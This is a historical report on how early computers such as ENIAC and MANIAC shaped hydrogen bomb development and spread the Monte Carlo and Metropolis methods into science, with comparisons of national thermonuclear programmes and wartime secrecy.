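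The 1945 figure seems sound, since Seidel's *From Mars to Minerva* also gives three months. The first improvement came between 1945 and 1947, when the staff found better ways to organize the work on the same machines. This saved a third of the elapsed time and nearly half of the labour.

MANIAC's speedup should be measured against 1950, when the laboratory was using improved punched-card machines. On that basis, MANIAC cut elapsed time by a factor of about 22 and staff time by a factor of 15 to 22. These gains were large, but much smaller than the gain in arithmetic speed, because people still had to prepare the numbers, check them and deal with the output. By 1974, these chores and getting access to the machine took up most of the half hour the job took.

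The table somewhat understates the progress, because the later calculations were more detailed. It also covers only one calculation, and Mark says a hydrogen bomb needed several of about this size.

### From one calculation to a whole project

A simple formula connects the speed of one step with the speed of the whole. Computer scientists know it as Amdahl's law. Let f be the fraction of a project's original time that goes on the step in question, and let s be the number of times faster that step becomes. Then:

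overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

The term 1 − f is the part of the project that takes as long as before, and f ÷ s is the time the faster part now takes, both as fractions of the original total. The imaginary laboratory from the start of this report spent 10 of its 200 days on calculation and then bought a computer ten times faster, so f is 0.05 and s is 10. The overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.95 + 0.005), or about 1.05. An infinitely fast computer would barely improve on this, because 1 ÷ 0.95 is also about 1.05.

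Calculation was a much larger part of the hydrogen bomb project. About twenty months passed between Ulam and Teller's report of March 1951 and the Mike test. Mark estimated that the new machines made any given complicated calculation at least ten times faster, so we set the speedup, s, to 10. No one recorded how long unfinished calculations held up the project during those twenty months, but we can try some values.

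| Months held up by calculation, with the new machines | Length of project without them | f | Overall speed-up | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 months | 0.34 | 1.5 | 9 months |
| 3 | 47 months | 0.64 | 2.4 | 2¼ years |
| 6 | 74 months | 0.81 | 3.7 | 4½ years |

In the middle row, 3 months of calculation would have become 30. With the other 17 months, the total would have been 47 months, and calculation would have made up 64% of it.

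These savings are probably too high for the assumed delays because the formula treats a project as a series of steps, while engineers can build some parts of a device as theorists work on others. The formula also assumes that a laboratory without fast computers would have done exactly the same calculations. It would instead have simplified them, hired more people with desk calculators, or accepted a higher risk that the test would fail.

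### Would the bomb have come later without them?

Mark said the programme might have been possible without the new machines but would have taken "many more years". If the machines were ten times faster, his estimate implies that the project spent about six months or more waiting for calculations, or less if they were twenty times faster. This is believable, because three computers were working almost full-time in 1952.

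Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, went further, telling Congress's atomic energy committee in 1953 that without the machines "our present progress would have been impossible". Both men had a reason to stress computers. Teller and his allies were accusing the laboratory of having wasted years, and Teller told the same committee that the country had lost four years and five months. Blaming a shortage of computers was more comfortable for the laboratory than admitting a lack of effort. But Mark's table is specific and records his own staff's experience, so it deserves more weight than the general claims on either side.

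Bethe denied that there had been any delay, because in January 1950 there was no clear technical programme to follow. If he was right, faster computers could not have brought the bomb much closer before 1951, since the laboratory would have used them on the wrong design.

Fitzpatrick's two accounts seem at first to disagree. In *Teller's Technical Nemeses*, she calls computing the bottleneck and says the lack of it held back the hydrogen bomb project. In her dissertation, she says it is "incorrect" to argue that computing slowed the programme as a whole. She lists other obstacles, including the tritium supply, the shortage of staff and the priority given to fission bombs, and notes that the Soviet Union managed its first thermonuclear test without high-speed computers.

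Treating the Super and the hydrogen bomb as separate projects resolves much of the contradiction. Computing was clearly the bottleneck in determining whether the Super would work. As late as June 1951, Bradbury expected no significant progress on that question until MANIAC could run a full calculation. For the Teller-Ulam design, enough machines became available within about a year of the idea. They saved a great deal of time, but the laboratory never had to wait for them as it had with the Super.

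The earlier shortage of computers could have delayed the bomb in one way. A good computer in 1947 might have exposed the Super's problems then, and people might have started looking for an alternative three years sooner. But Ulam and Everett exposed those problems in 1950 without a computer, using the Monte Carlo method, dice and slide rules. Ulam had proposed the method by early 1947, when the dice and slide rules were already available. The two men did benefit from plans that others had drawn up in 1948 and 1949 for a machine calculation, so they could not simply have done the same work two or three years earlier. A cruder attempt was probably possible, but the laboratory had few people to spare for it, with eight theorists at the end of 1946 and a fission programme to run.

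## How did methods made for weapons spread to the rest of science?

Los Alamos had already run the Monte Carlo method on ENIAC by the time Ulam and Everett threw dice for their Super calculations. In 1948 the lab used the machine to simulate the paths of neutrons through fission bombs, first to test the method and then for weapons work. Scientists met in Los Angeles in mid-1949 to discuss the method. Researchers now use it in fields from particle physics to finance.

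Ulam had the idea for the Monte Carlo method in 1946, while he was recovering from an illness and playing solitaire. He tried to calculate the chance of winning a game, gave up, and wondered whether it would be more practical to lay out a hundred games and count the wins. *Stan Ulam, John von Neumann, and the Monte Carlo Method* (Eckhardt, 1987) quotes his account. Statisticians already knew about this kind of sampling, but it took so much arithmetic that few people used it. Enrico Fermi had done it by hand in Rome in the 1930s, on nights when he couldn't sleep, and surprised his colleagues with the accuracy of his predictions. *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method* (Metropolis, 1987) tells Fermi's story and explains the name, which Metropolis suggested because Ulam had an uncle who borrowed money from relatives to go to Monte Carlo.

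### Following particles through a wall

In a simple example, particles enter a wall 20 centimetres thick head-on and travel an average of 10 centimetres between collisions with its atoms. At each collision there is a 50% chance that the wall absorbs the particle, a 25% chance that the particle carries on and a 25% chance that it turns straight back. What share of the particles gets through?

A person can follow one particle by hand by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1 and moving the particle −10 × ln u centimetres, where ln is the natural logarithm. This makes short flights more common than long ones, in the right proportions. A flight is longer than d centimetres when u is below e^(−d/10), which happens with probability e^(−d/10), and this is also the fraction of particles that travel further than d centimetres without a collision. A second random number decides what happens at the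 collision. If it is below 0.50, the wall absorbs the particle. If it is from 0.50 to 0.75, the particle carries on, and if it is above 0.75, the particle turns back.

| Particle | First flight | First collision | Second flight | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 gives 4.9 cm | 0.32: absorbed | | Absorbed |
| 2 | 0.09 gives 24.1 cm | | | Through |
| 3 | 0.37 gives 9.9 cm | 0.58: carries on | 0.72 gives 3.3 cm, to a depth of 13.2 cm | 0.17: absorbed |
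| 4 | 0.55 gives 6.0 cm | 0.91: turns back | 0.48 gives 7.3 cm | Out of the front |
| 5 | 0.28 gives 12.7 cm | 0.66: carries on | 0.41 gives 8.9 cm, to a depth of 21.6 cm | Through |
| 6 | 0.83 gives 1.9 cm | 0.05: absorbed | | Absorbed |

Two of the six particles got through, or 33%. This wall is simple enough to solve exactly, and the answer is 23.6%, so six particles were too few. Eckhardt gives the general rule that the error is proportional to √(V/N), where N is the number of cases and V is the variance, a measure of how much the result differs from case to case. Here each particle either gets through or doesn't, so V is 0.236 × 0.764, or about 0.18.

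| Particles followed | Typical error, in percentage points | Time by hand, at a minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17 | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 10,000 | 0.42 | about 4 working weeks |
| 1,000,000 | 0.042 | about 8 working years |

Ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the work, so the method was of limited use before electronic computers. Mathematicians also found ways to get more accuracy from the same number of cases. In the wall example, we could give every particle a weight of 1 and halve the weight at each collision, so that the wall never absorbs a particle outright. Adding up the weights of the particles that get through gives the same answer on average, with less random variation. Such methods matter most for thick radiation shields, where perhaps one particle in many thousands gets through.

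The exact formula works only because these particles move along a single line and every collision has the same odds. If the particles could move at angles, or if the odds depended on their speed, there would usually be no formula, but the Monte Carlo calculation would only need a longer list of odds. Los Alamos had this difficulty with neutrons.

### The plan of March 1947 and the new ENIAC

On 11 March 1947 von Neumann sent an 81-step plan for such a calculation to Robert Richtmyer, who then led the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos. Each punched card would represent one neutron, and ENIAC would read the card, work out what happened to the neutron next and punch a new card. Von Neumann estimated that following 100 neutrons through 100 collisions each would take about five hours. *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, by Haigh, Priestley and Rope, uses the surviving diagrams, code and log book to reconstruct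 what happened next.

Von Neumann expected the plan to take up 80 to 90% of what ENIAC's cables and switches could control. By mid-May his collaborators had turned to the more ambitious idea of changing how people programmed the machine. They would write a program as a list of two-digit codes and set it on the function tables, which had been designed for drag curves. Fixed wiring would make ENIAC read each code, carry it out and go on to the next, or jump to another part of the list depending on a result. The version that ran in spring 1948 had 79 instructions. Operators still set the codes by hand, but they no longer had to rewire the machine for each problem, and a program could be as long as the tables had room for.

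Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Metropolis wrote that he and Klara von Neumann, John's wife, designed the new controls in about two months and installed them in two weeks, but he seems to have finished a job that others had begun. Metropolis himself wrote that Richard Clippinger of the Ballistic Research Laboratory had suggested the conversion. ENIAC in Action, a website that publishes many of the original papers, lists a July 1947 plan by the mathematician Adele Goldstine as the earliest to survive. Contractors led by Jean Bartik, formerly Jean Jennings, also worked on the conversion.

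Klara von Neumann took over most of the work of turning the plan into a program. She was 35 when she started, in about June 1947, and her formal education in mathematics had ended at an English boarding school. She later wrote that she had passed the final examination only because her teacher appreciated that she admitted she hadn't understood a word. She found programming "just like a very amusing and rather intricate jigsaw puzzle".

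The new system let the group put much more into the program. In the original plan, every card had to contain its own random numbers. Now ENIAC could produce them itself by squaring a number and keeping the middle digits. For example, with four digits, 5731 squared is 32,844,361, which gives 8443, and squaring that gives 2842. These numbers are not truly random, and the sequence eventually repeats, but ENIAC could calculate them much faster than it could read cards. The program contained the instructions for this step only once and jumped to them whenever it needed a number. Haigh and colleagues believe this was the first time a computer had run a subroutine of that kind.

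### Ten days in spring, three weeks in autumn

Klara von Neumann and Metropolis ran the program on ENIAC at Aberdeen in April and May 1948, after Los Alamos formally requested the machine. Each cycle began with 100 cards, one for each neutron. ENIAC followed each neutron for a fixed period of simulated time, and the operators sorted the output cards. If a neutron had caused a fission, its card went back into the machine so that ENIAC could follow the new neutrons. At the end of the period, the staff copied or discarded cards to bring the deck back to 100.

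The main work took ten days. In a letter written just after it ended, John von Neumann reported that ENIAC had completed 160 cycles on seven problems, running 16 hours a day and producing results for half of that time. That comes to 80 productive hours, or half an hour per cycle. Metropolis later remembered nine problems, but the letter is better evidence. Although the program did a great deal of arithmetic, its speed depended mainly on how quickly ENIAC could read and punch cards.

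The spring problems were mostly a test of the method. The autumn run, from 22 October to 7 November 1948, included calculations for actual weapons. Klara von Neumann and her colleagues had changed the program so that each deck of cards could go back into the machine without sorting. ENIAC punched about 100,000 cards, up from a little over 20,000 in the spring. On 18 November John von Neumann wrote that the run seemed to have been successful, although nobody had analysed the cards yet.

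On 7 February 1949, three months after the run ended, Ulam wrote to him that "our electronic computation is wrong in the Problem No. 4". Metropolis had worked out which problem was affected, and the laboratory had to repeat it. Checking 100,000 cards was slow, so the faster machine had moved some of the delay from calculating to checking. Mark complained that for serious work on this project ENIAC was still at "an experimental stage". Even so, staff from Los Alamos and Argonne, another government nuclear laboratory, made at least three more trips to Aberdeen in 1949 and 1950 to use it for Monte Carlo calculations.

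### From neutrons to almost anything

The general method did not stay secret for long. In 1948 Ulam told the Atomic Energy Commission that it could also be applied to cosmic ray showers. In 1949, the year of the Los Angeles meeting, he and Metropolis described it in a statistics journal.

The most widely used version came from MANIAC. In 1953 Metropolis, Marshall and Arianna Rosenbluth, and Edward and Augusta Teller published a way to calculate the properties of any substance made of interacting particles. The difficulty was that if a computer places particles at random, nearly all the arrangements it produces are ones that would almost never occur in nature. Gubernatis (2005), in *Marshall Rosenbluth and the Metropolis algorithm*, describes the solution:

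1. Start with any arrangement and propose a small random move of one particle.
2. If the move lowers the energy, accept it.
3. If it raises the energy by ΔE, accept it with probability e^(−ΔE/kT), where T is the temperature and k is a constant of physics.
4. If the move fails, count the old arrangement again. Then try the next particle.

Suppose a system has only two arrangements, A and B, and B should occur half as often as A at the chosen temperature. With 200 copies of the system in A and 100 in B, the rule accepts half of the 200 moves from A to B and all 100 moves from B to A, so the counts stay at 200 and 100, the correct ratio. The rule uses only the ratio between the two probabilities, so nobody has to add up all the possible arrangements, which would be impossible for a real substance.

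The method is usually called the Metropolis algorithm, after the first name on the paper. At a conference in 2003, Marshall Rosenbluth recalled that Metropolis had contributed only computer time, that Teller had made the crucial suggestion, and that he himself and Arianna had done all the work. Arianna told Gubernatis that she had written the program from scratch. They were recalling events from fifty years earlier, but both had taken part, and Marshall didn't ask to rename the algorithm.

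The Rosenbluths had come to Los Alamos to work on the hydrogen bomb, but their paper was about a simple model of melting in which the particles were flat disks that could not overlap. None of the paper's five authors used the rule again. A few years later another scientist, Wood, connected it to a general branch of probability theory, and it became clear that the rule could sample almost any set of probabilities. Scientists have since used it to study superconductors and the folding of long molecules, simulate financial markets and refine cancer treatments.

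### Other science on the weapons computers

Fermi arrived at Los Alamos in summer 1952, during the busiest year of hydrogen bomb calculations, and learned to program MANIAC. He wanted to analyse experiments in which he and his colleagues in Chicago had fired pions, which are short-lived particles, at protons. According to Seidel, MANIAC took five minutes to solve a set of six equations that had taken weeks by hand. Even if "weeks" meant only two working weeks, MANIAC was nearly a thousand times faster.

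Experiments had suggested that the proton has a short-lived excited state, now known as the delta. In *Metropolis, Monte Carlo, and the MANIAC*, Fermi's colleague Herbert Anderson recalled that MANIAC found several other solutions that fitted the data well, so Fermi could not be sure the state was real. As "a caution to us all", Anderson noted that two graduate students without an advanced computer got the right answer using graphs and some simplifying assumptions.

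The next summer Fermi, Ulam and John Pasta simulated a vibrating string that deviated slightly from the simple law of springs. They started it in one pattern of vibration and expected the energy to spread among the others, which it did. One day they got into an argument and let the machine run past its normal stopping point, and nearly all the energy returned to the original pattern. They suspected a fault, but a second run gave the same result. This accidental discovery, made possible by the computer, helped start the modern study of nonlinear systems, in which effects are not proportional to their causes.

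Other projects produced less. The physicist George Gamow used MANIAC to look for the rule by which the four units of DNA specify the twenty amino acids in proteins, but biochemists found it through experiments in the 1960s. The chess program, which left out the bishops, was mostly for fun, though Anderson thought it had lessons for later games of strategy.

ENIAC's best-known civilian work was on the weather. In 1950 a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney used it to make the first computer forecasts, four in all, each for 24 hours ahead. WMO's *Weather and Climate Forecasting* says each took about 24 hours to compute, so the team could at best keep pace with the weather. The forecasts were for past weather, from early 1949. Beforehand, three women, Norma Gilbarg, Ellen-Kristine Eliassen and Margaret Smagorinsky, spent hundreds of hours working through equations by hand. Smithsonian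 Magazine suggests that Klara von Neumann may have made the biggest contribution. If so, skills she had learned on bomb calculations went directly into weather forecasting. *The First Numerical Weather Prediction on ENIAC* (2011) recounts how the meteorologist Peter Lynch later repeated the work on a mobile phone in less than a second.

People also took these skills to other laboratories. The physicist Luis Alvarez had seen MANIAC at Los Alamos, and at Berkeley he hired Frank Solmitz, whom Fermi had trained, to write programs for analysing photographs of particle tracks. An experienced physicist could do only a few of these analyses a day by hand. A colleague wrote another program, GAME, that mixed a graph of real results with graphs of random fluctuations. The first physicist to try it picked out two of the random graphs as significant and dismissed the graph of his own results. C. N. Yang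 thought nobody would have discovered the omega meson in 1961 without a computer.

### What the laboratories did for computers

The weapons laboratories also influenced the machines that other scientists later used. In 1955 Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, commissioned LARC, one of the first computers to use transistors. IBM lost that contract and offered to build a faster machine, STRETCH, for Los Alamos. STRETCH's project manager later testified that IBM wanted support from an organization that could afford new technology. He did not recall considering any organization besides Los Alamos.

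Los Alamos staff helped choose the instructions for IBM's STRETCH computer, which was meant to run Monte Carlo programs 240 times faster than the earlier IBM 704. STRETCH fell short of that goal, but the US Weather Bureau and other organizations used it, and it contributed many ideas to System/360, IBM's main family of computers in the 1960s. Livermore then ordered the first Control Data 6600, the leading supercomputer of the 1960s.

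The laboratories probably affected the largest scientific machines more than computing as a whole, because business customers would have paid for faster computers anyway. The laboratories continued to influence the largest machines after the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever* reports that they took turns building the world's largest computers as simulation replaced the tests. However, Richtmyer complained in 1965 that weak mathematical methods limited scientists more often than weak computers did.

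### Could anyone have kept the method military?

The seven problems of spring 1948 used the same program, and the operators switched between them by resetting some of the numbers on one function table. The rules for choosing random flights and collisions were not specific to weapons, so with data for concrete or lead, much the same steps could have been used to calculate a radiation shield. Haigh and colleagues call the cross-section data, which were specific to weapons, the most militarily sensitive part of the operation. Los Alamos could therefore publish the method and keep the data secret.

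The laboratory could have tried to keep the method secret too. That might have delayed other users, but probably not for long, because Fermi had already invented it independently and the mathematics of sampling was old. The laboratory would also have missed out on some help, such as the mathematician D. H. Lehmer's suggestion of a better way to produce random numbers than von Neumann's, whose numbers could start repeating too soon.

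The case for separation is stronger for complete weapons-design programs, which combine calculations of neutrons, moving materials and radiation with secret data. Some of their methods were also more specialized than Monte Carlo. Harlow and Metropolis admit that the techniques for calculating radiation at very high temperatures seemed at first to have few other uses, but astrophysicists and laser scientists found some. Methods for calculating the flow of materials in a bomb spread further, to studies of blood flow, ocean currents and nuclear reactor safety.

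According to Hutterer's *From Monte Carlo to Exascale*, Los Alamos scientists devised MCNP, a general program for tracking particles through matter, in 1977, and the laboratory released it to the public in 1983. Engineers and scientists around the world still use it.

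## Did other countries need such computers for their hydrogen bombs?

Four more countries tested hydrogen bombs in the sixteen years after Mike, and their designers had very different computers. Comparing the countries is a rough test of how much computing mattered. The intervals below come from *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008). Pierre Billaud was one of the French bomb's main designers.

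| Country | First fission test | First thermonuclear test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3½ months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | August 1953 | 4 years |
| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957 | 4 years 7 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |

Computing power did not set the pace of hydrogen bomb development. France was the slowest to develop one, even though its designers had a STRETCH, the machine IBM had developed for Los Alamos. China was the fastest, with much weaker machines.

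The intervals are a crude measure, partly because countries started work on the hydrogen bomb at different points. China set up a group to study it in December 1960, nearly four years before its first fission test, according to *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Hui Zhang, 2024). *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (Goncharov, 1997) records that American physicists discussed the idea in 1942 and that a Soviet team took it up in June 1946. Measured from those dates, the United States took about ten years, the Soviet Union seven and China six and a half.

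Later programmes also knew that a hydrogen bomb could work, which Los Alamos had not known, but they did not necessarily know much else. Chinese researchers borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from a Beijing library and found only a single mention of "Edward Teller's brilliant idea", with no hint of what it was.

### Soviet calculations, by hand and by machine

The Soviet interval depends on which test counts as the first hydrogen bomb. The device tested in August 1953, nicknamed the layer cake, was 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, according to *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017), but it was not of the Teller-Ulam type. A panel led by Hans Bethe studied the device's radioactive debris for the US government and found "a substantial thermonuclear reaction", but decided that the device was not a hydrogen bomb by the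 panel's definition, according to History News Network's *A Hydrogen Bomb by Any Other Name*. Wellerstein and Geist think the American habit of downgrading the device arose partly from nationalism.

Soviet designers tested their first megaton-range hydrogen bomb in November 1955, according to *Sakharov's turning point* (2014). If that test is the endpoint, the Soviet interval is six years and three months, only a year shorter than the American one.

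Soviet work on the layer cake began without electronic computers. In 1948 the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov was told to set up a laboratory to calculate the explosions of atomic and later hydrogen bombs, according to the biographical page *Andrey Nikolaevich*. No Soviet electronic computer worked until the end of 1951, so his staff must have begun with desk calculators. The physicist Lev Landau's group also worked by hand, on a problem similar to one that the Americans had put off until they had better machines.

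The existing methods would have taken Landau's group years, so it had to invent a faster one. This was hard because rounding errors, which had also troubled ENIAC's programmers, can grow from step to step. If a method makes every error 10% larger at each step, an error grows to nearly 14,000 times its original size after 100 steps, and the answer is worthless however careful the arithmetic. The new method kept errors under control. In this case, better mathematics partly made up for the lack of a computer.

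The first Soviet computers were ready in time to help a little. *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001) describes two small ones, MESM in Kiev, finished in December 1951, and M-1 in Moscow, which started running a few months later. Mathematicians who supported the weapons programmes made several long trips from Moscow to Kiev in 1952 and 1953 to use MESM, and nuclear weapons designers were the first users of M-1. It is unclear how much of this work was for the layer cake. Fitzpatrick's remark that the Soviet Union managed its first thermonuclear test without high-speed computers is therefore fair, though the designers had some help from electronic computers.

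A secret Soviet report of 1952 listed three large digital computers under construction in the Soviet Union, compared with 11 running and 10 more under construction in the United States. The first large Soviet machine, STRELA, went to a group of weapons mathematicians in 1953, so the designers of the 1955 bomb probably had much more computing power than those of the layer cake. Computing time was still scarce, and in December 1955 the group's director complained that 140 hours that month on the Academy of Sciences' computers was "clearly insufficient" and asked for at least 50 hours a week.

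In *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996), Goncharov, who worked at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, judges that espionage also aided the early Soviet theoretical work, but that Soviet scientists developed many important ideas independently. He reports that specific information about the Super reached Moscow in September 1945. It may not have been worth much, since Los Alamos later abandoned that concept.

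Goncharov also thinks that calculation mattered for finding the right concept, not only for working out its details. In May 1946 von Neumann and the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, applied for a patent on a way to ignite the Super that anticipated part of the Teller-Ulam design. Goncharov argues that nobody could develop the proposal at the time because mathematical modelling was not good enough. This is plausible, but the two men had proposed it as an improvement to the Super, and people may simply have failed to see its wider use.

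Britain is a less useful comparison because its engineers had built stored-program computers in the 1940s, before the country had a fission bomb. Its weapons laboratory at Aldermaston therefore never had to work without such machines, as Tikhonov's staff did in 1948. The dates alone cannot show how much time the computers saved.

### China: from hand-cranked calculators to the J501

China had Soviet help at first. According to the Nuclear Museum, a Soviet delegation came to Beijing in 1958 to explain how a nuclear weapon is made. The Soviet Union ended this help in 1959 and did not share the design of a hydrogen bomb.

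In April 1960, a small team began the calculations for China's first fission bomb on four hand-cranked calculators, working in three shifts a day. The first result took more than 20 days, according to *试论秦元勋教授在“两弹”(原子弹、氢弹)突破中的贡献*, an essay by the mathematician Zhang Suochun (2011) on a colleague's part in the programme. The team then repeated the work eight times over nearly a year because one number kept disagreeing with a figure from a Soviet adviser. In 1961 the physicist Zhou Guangzhao proved theoretically that the adviser's figure was impossible. A new Chinese computer, the 104, then gave results within about 5% of the hand calculations. The adviser's figure appeared once on a printout, as a momentary peak produced by the numerical method, with no physical meaning.

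The 104 could do 10,000 additions a second, slightly fewer than MANIAC. Yu Min, who led the theoretical work on the hydrogen bomb, and his group of young researchers used it along with a slide rule and a blackboard, according to Caixin Global's *China's 'Father of the H-Bomb' Dies at 93* (2019). By 1965 the designers also had the 119 in Beijing and the J501 in Shanghai. Each could do about 50,000 operations a second, roughly four times MANIAC's speed if operations and additions are comparable.

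In early 1965 the Chinese designers re-examined a concept similar to the Super. Their Monte Carlo group ran many simulations and found that the fuel always lost more energy than it produced, so they dropped the idea within months. Los Alamos had taken until 1950 to become that pessimistic about the Super. The Chinese group had better machines than Los Alamos had used, but Yu Min had also already spent four years on the physics.

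That September more than 50 researchers went to Shanghai to use the J501 around the clock. They were supposed to improve a layer-cake bomb. The computer was so unreliable that physicists checked each calculation by hand, and its memory was so small that the first programs lost track of some of the neutrons. When the programmer Liu Yuqin got a result of three megatons, far more than anyone had expected, the room broke into cheers. Liu had entered the wrong mass for the fuel, which made the simulated fuel much denser than it should have been. Colleagues later recalled the mistake as the clue that density was what mattered.

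Yu Min had meanwhile been studying the printouts and lecturing on why the layer cake burned so poorly, and he worked out how a different design could compress the fuel. He explained it to a colleague during a walk on 29 October. The group ran it on the J501 on 1 November and got the results he had expected. Physical reasoning probably contributed more to the idea than Liu's mistake did, but the computer let the group test the idea within days.

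The machines were still too slow and too small for the full two-dimensional calculations the design needed. The Monte Carlo group spent half a year writing a compromise, which Zhang Suochun says might count as a 1¼-dimensional program. Yu Min was later pleased that the tests had closely matched the program's predictions on several key quantities, even though the methods were not very accurate. China tested the principle at reduced power in December 1966, only two years and two months after its first atomic test. Hui Zhang counts this as China's first hydrogen bomb test. His account relies heavily on participants' memoirs, which may make the work sound more dramatic than it was.

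### France had a STRETCH but no concept

The French designers worked at Limeil, near Paris, for the military branch of the country's Atomic Energy Commission. Billaud directed the centre from 1962 to 1966. He and his colleagues knew that hydrogen bombs worked and which fuel they used. They also had powerful American computers, although the US government refused to sell France some others. But the Defence Ministry would not pay for research on a hydrogen bomb and kept them busy with fission weapons.

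In June 1965 the head of Limeil's fusion branch proposed putting all the available computing power into a new simulation program. He said this was the only sure way to solve the problem, and some of his colleagues also believed that the existing programs were wrong or inadequate. Billaud refused, because other projects needed the machines and because he thought the real obstacle was that nobody knew how to build the weapon, so a more accurate program would have nothing suitable to simulate. The dispute became so bitter that Billaud replaced the branch head with a young physicist, Luc Dagens.

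Billaud and Dagens used the STRETCH to study the more basic question of how well the fuel would burn at various starting densities and temperatures. By the end of the year they knew that the fuel had to be much denser than normal. "We had no idea how to reach such high values", Billaud writes. The simulations could show what would happen under given conditions, but somebody still had to think of a device that would create those conditions.

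In January 1966 President de Gaulle, alarmed that China might get a hydrogen bomb first, demanded that France test one by 1968. Billaud lost his post at Limeil that spring. Two test explosions in the autumn made disappointing progress towards a hydrogen bomb, but they confirmed that the simulation programs and their data were sound. This supports Billaud's side of the 1965 argument, unless the programs had improved a great deal since then.

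The idea came in early 1967, partly from computer runs in which Joseph Crozier noticed an effect he could not explain. Bernard Lemaire worked out the cause, and in April Michel Carayol used the effect in a design equivalent to Teller and Ulam's. More computing in 1965 might have produced the same effect sooner, so Billaud's distinction between a conceptual problem and a computing problem is less clear than he suggests. But by 1967 several people at Limeil were looking for a way to compress the fuel, and if they hadn't been, they might have dismissed the effect as an error.

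Carayol's note was short, and he did little to promote it. Dagens kept working on his own designs, and Billaud admits that he did not react positively either. In early September the laboratory scheduled three tests for the next summer, and only one was for Carayol's design.

Two weeks later a tip arrived from London. William Cook, who had directed hydrogen bomb research at Aldermaston in the 1950s, had given the French military attaché some brief technical information. From this the laboratory's deputy head recognized that Carayol was right, and within days the French dropped the other designs. Billaud thinks the tip saved only one or two months, because early calculations would soon have shown that the other designs were inefficient. His article is partly an argument about who deserves credit for the bomb, so he is not a neutral judge. But if he has dated Carayol's note correctly, the French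 had the idea five months before the tip.

France tested its first hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968, eight and a half years after its first fission test and 31 months after de Gaulle demanded the bomb. Most of the eight and a half years had passed before the government made the hydrogen bomb a priority. China had taken 32 months to get from its first fission test to a hydrogen bomb.

### From the idea to the test

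Every country in the table had electronic computers by the time it tested a bomb of the Teller-Ulam type, so these cases cannot confirm or refute Mark's view that the work would have taken many more years without computers. Comparing them can give some idea of how much difference a better computer made.

The countries are best compared on the stage after designers had found the right concept, when there was something definite to calculate. The United States took 20 months from Ulam and Teller's report to the Mike test. China took 14 months from Yu Min's first successful runs to the test of December 1966. France took 16 months from Carayol's note to its first test, though the laboratory made little use of the note for five of those months. Computers improved enormously between 1952 and 1968, but this stage shortened by at most about a third.

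Mark's estimate implies that the American project spent about six months waiting for calculations. Without that wait, it would have taken 14 months, the same as China's. The exact match is a coincidence, because China's test was at reduced power and the Americans were building the first device of its kind. But the similarity suggests that by the 1960s the bottleneck was building the device and preparing the test.

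## Who could use the early machines, and what was kept secret?

Los Alamos did its hydrogen bomb calculations on whatever computers it could borrow, including some that astronomers and census officials also used. Because it shared these machines, it could not keep the weapons work secret by restricting access to computers. The table lists six layers that someone could control and what the US government did about each.

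| Layer | Meaning | Main control until early 1946 | Main control from then to the mid-1950s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | The computer and its design | Military secrecy | Almost none on the design, but few machines existed |
| Time | Hours on somebody's computer | The Army's permission | The owner's permission |
| People | Those who worked on weapons problems | Wartime clearance | Clearance under the Atomic Energy Act |
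| Data | Measured facts about nuclear materials | Military secrecy | Restricted Data |
| Program | The method and the instructions | Military secrecy | General methods open, weapons programs secret |
| Results | The output and what people concluded from it | Military secrecy | Restricted Data |

### ENIAC in the newspapers

At first even ENIAC's existence was secret, according to Harlow and Metropolis. On 16 February 1946 the War Department (1946) announced it in a press release as a machine for all branches of science and engineering. The Army Air Forces Weather Service and makers of jet engines and electron tubes had expressed interest. The department thought the machine might let aircraft designers build fewer expensive models.

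The release also praised ENIAC's speed on its first problem without revealing that the problem was the Los Alamos calculation on igniting the Super. The release listed nuclear physics among the "peacetime problems" that ENIAC could solve, and mentioned the blast of an atomic bomb only as an example of something too complex for trial and error.

The War Department said that the problem would have taken trained human computers 100 person-years and that ENIAC finished it in two weeks, with only two hours of electronic computing. Fitzpatrick's history gives six weeks and one million punched cards, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Processing a million cards in two hours would mean about 139 cards a second, so the two hours must exclude at least the time spent reading and punching cards.

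The physicists' report on the calculation stayed secret much longer than the machine did. In 1998, Fitzpatrick still listed it as secret, 52 years after the press release.

### Giving the design away

In summer 1946 the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School, whose engineers had built ENIAC, ran a course on designing electronic computers. About thirty people attended by invitation, mostly from American universities, companies and government laboratories. Maurice Wilkes came from Cambridge in England and went home to build EDSAC, which first ran in 1949. Haigh and colleagues note that von Neumann also discussed possible uses of the Monte Carlo method in his lecture on 13 August, seven months before he sent Los Alamos his plan for simulating neutrons in a bomb.

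His group at Princeton then issued reports on how to design and program a computer. Ralph Slutz and another engineer in the group invented a new kind of memory and wrote to Robert Oppenheimer, the Institute's director, to suggest opening the invention to the public, according to the biographical page *Ralph J. Slutz*. Engineers around the world reused the basic Princeton design in more than twenty other computers, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Computing and the Manhattan Project* (2014).

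MANIAC was one of them, and it still took a lot of work to build even though the design was free. Metropolis spent a year in Princeton learning about the machine there. His team at Los Alamos started building in early 1949 and soon caught up with Princeton on the arithmetic unit, but Princeton was having trouble with its memory, so Los Alamos had to develop its own. Skilled people also took the design with them when they changed jobs. Slutz, for example, moved to the National Bureau of Standards and had a large part in building SEAC.

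The Army let outsiders use ENIAC too. The press release had cited the British physicist Douglas Hartree's 15 years of calculations on atomic structure as an example of the drudgery the machine would end. Hartree came to Philadelphia the same year and ran an airflow problem on it. Charney's weather team used it in 1950.

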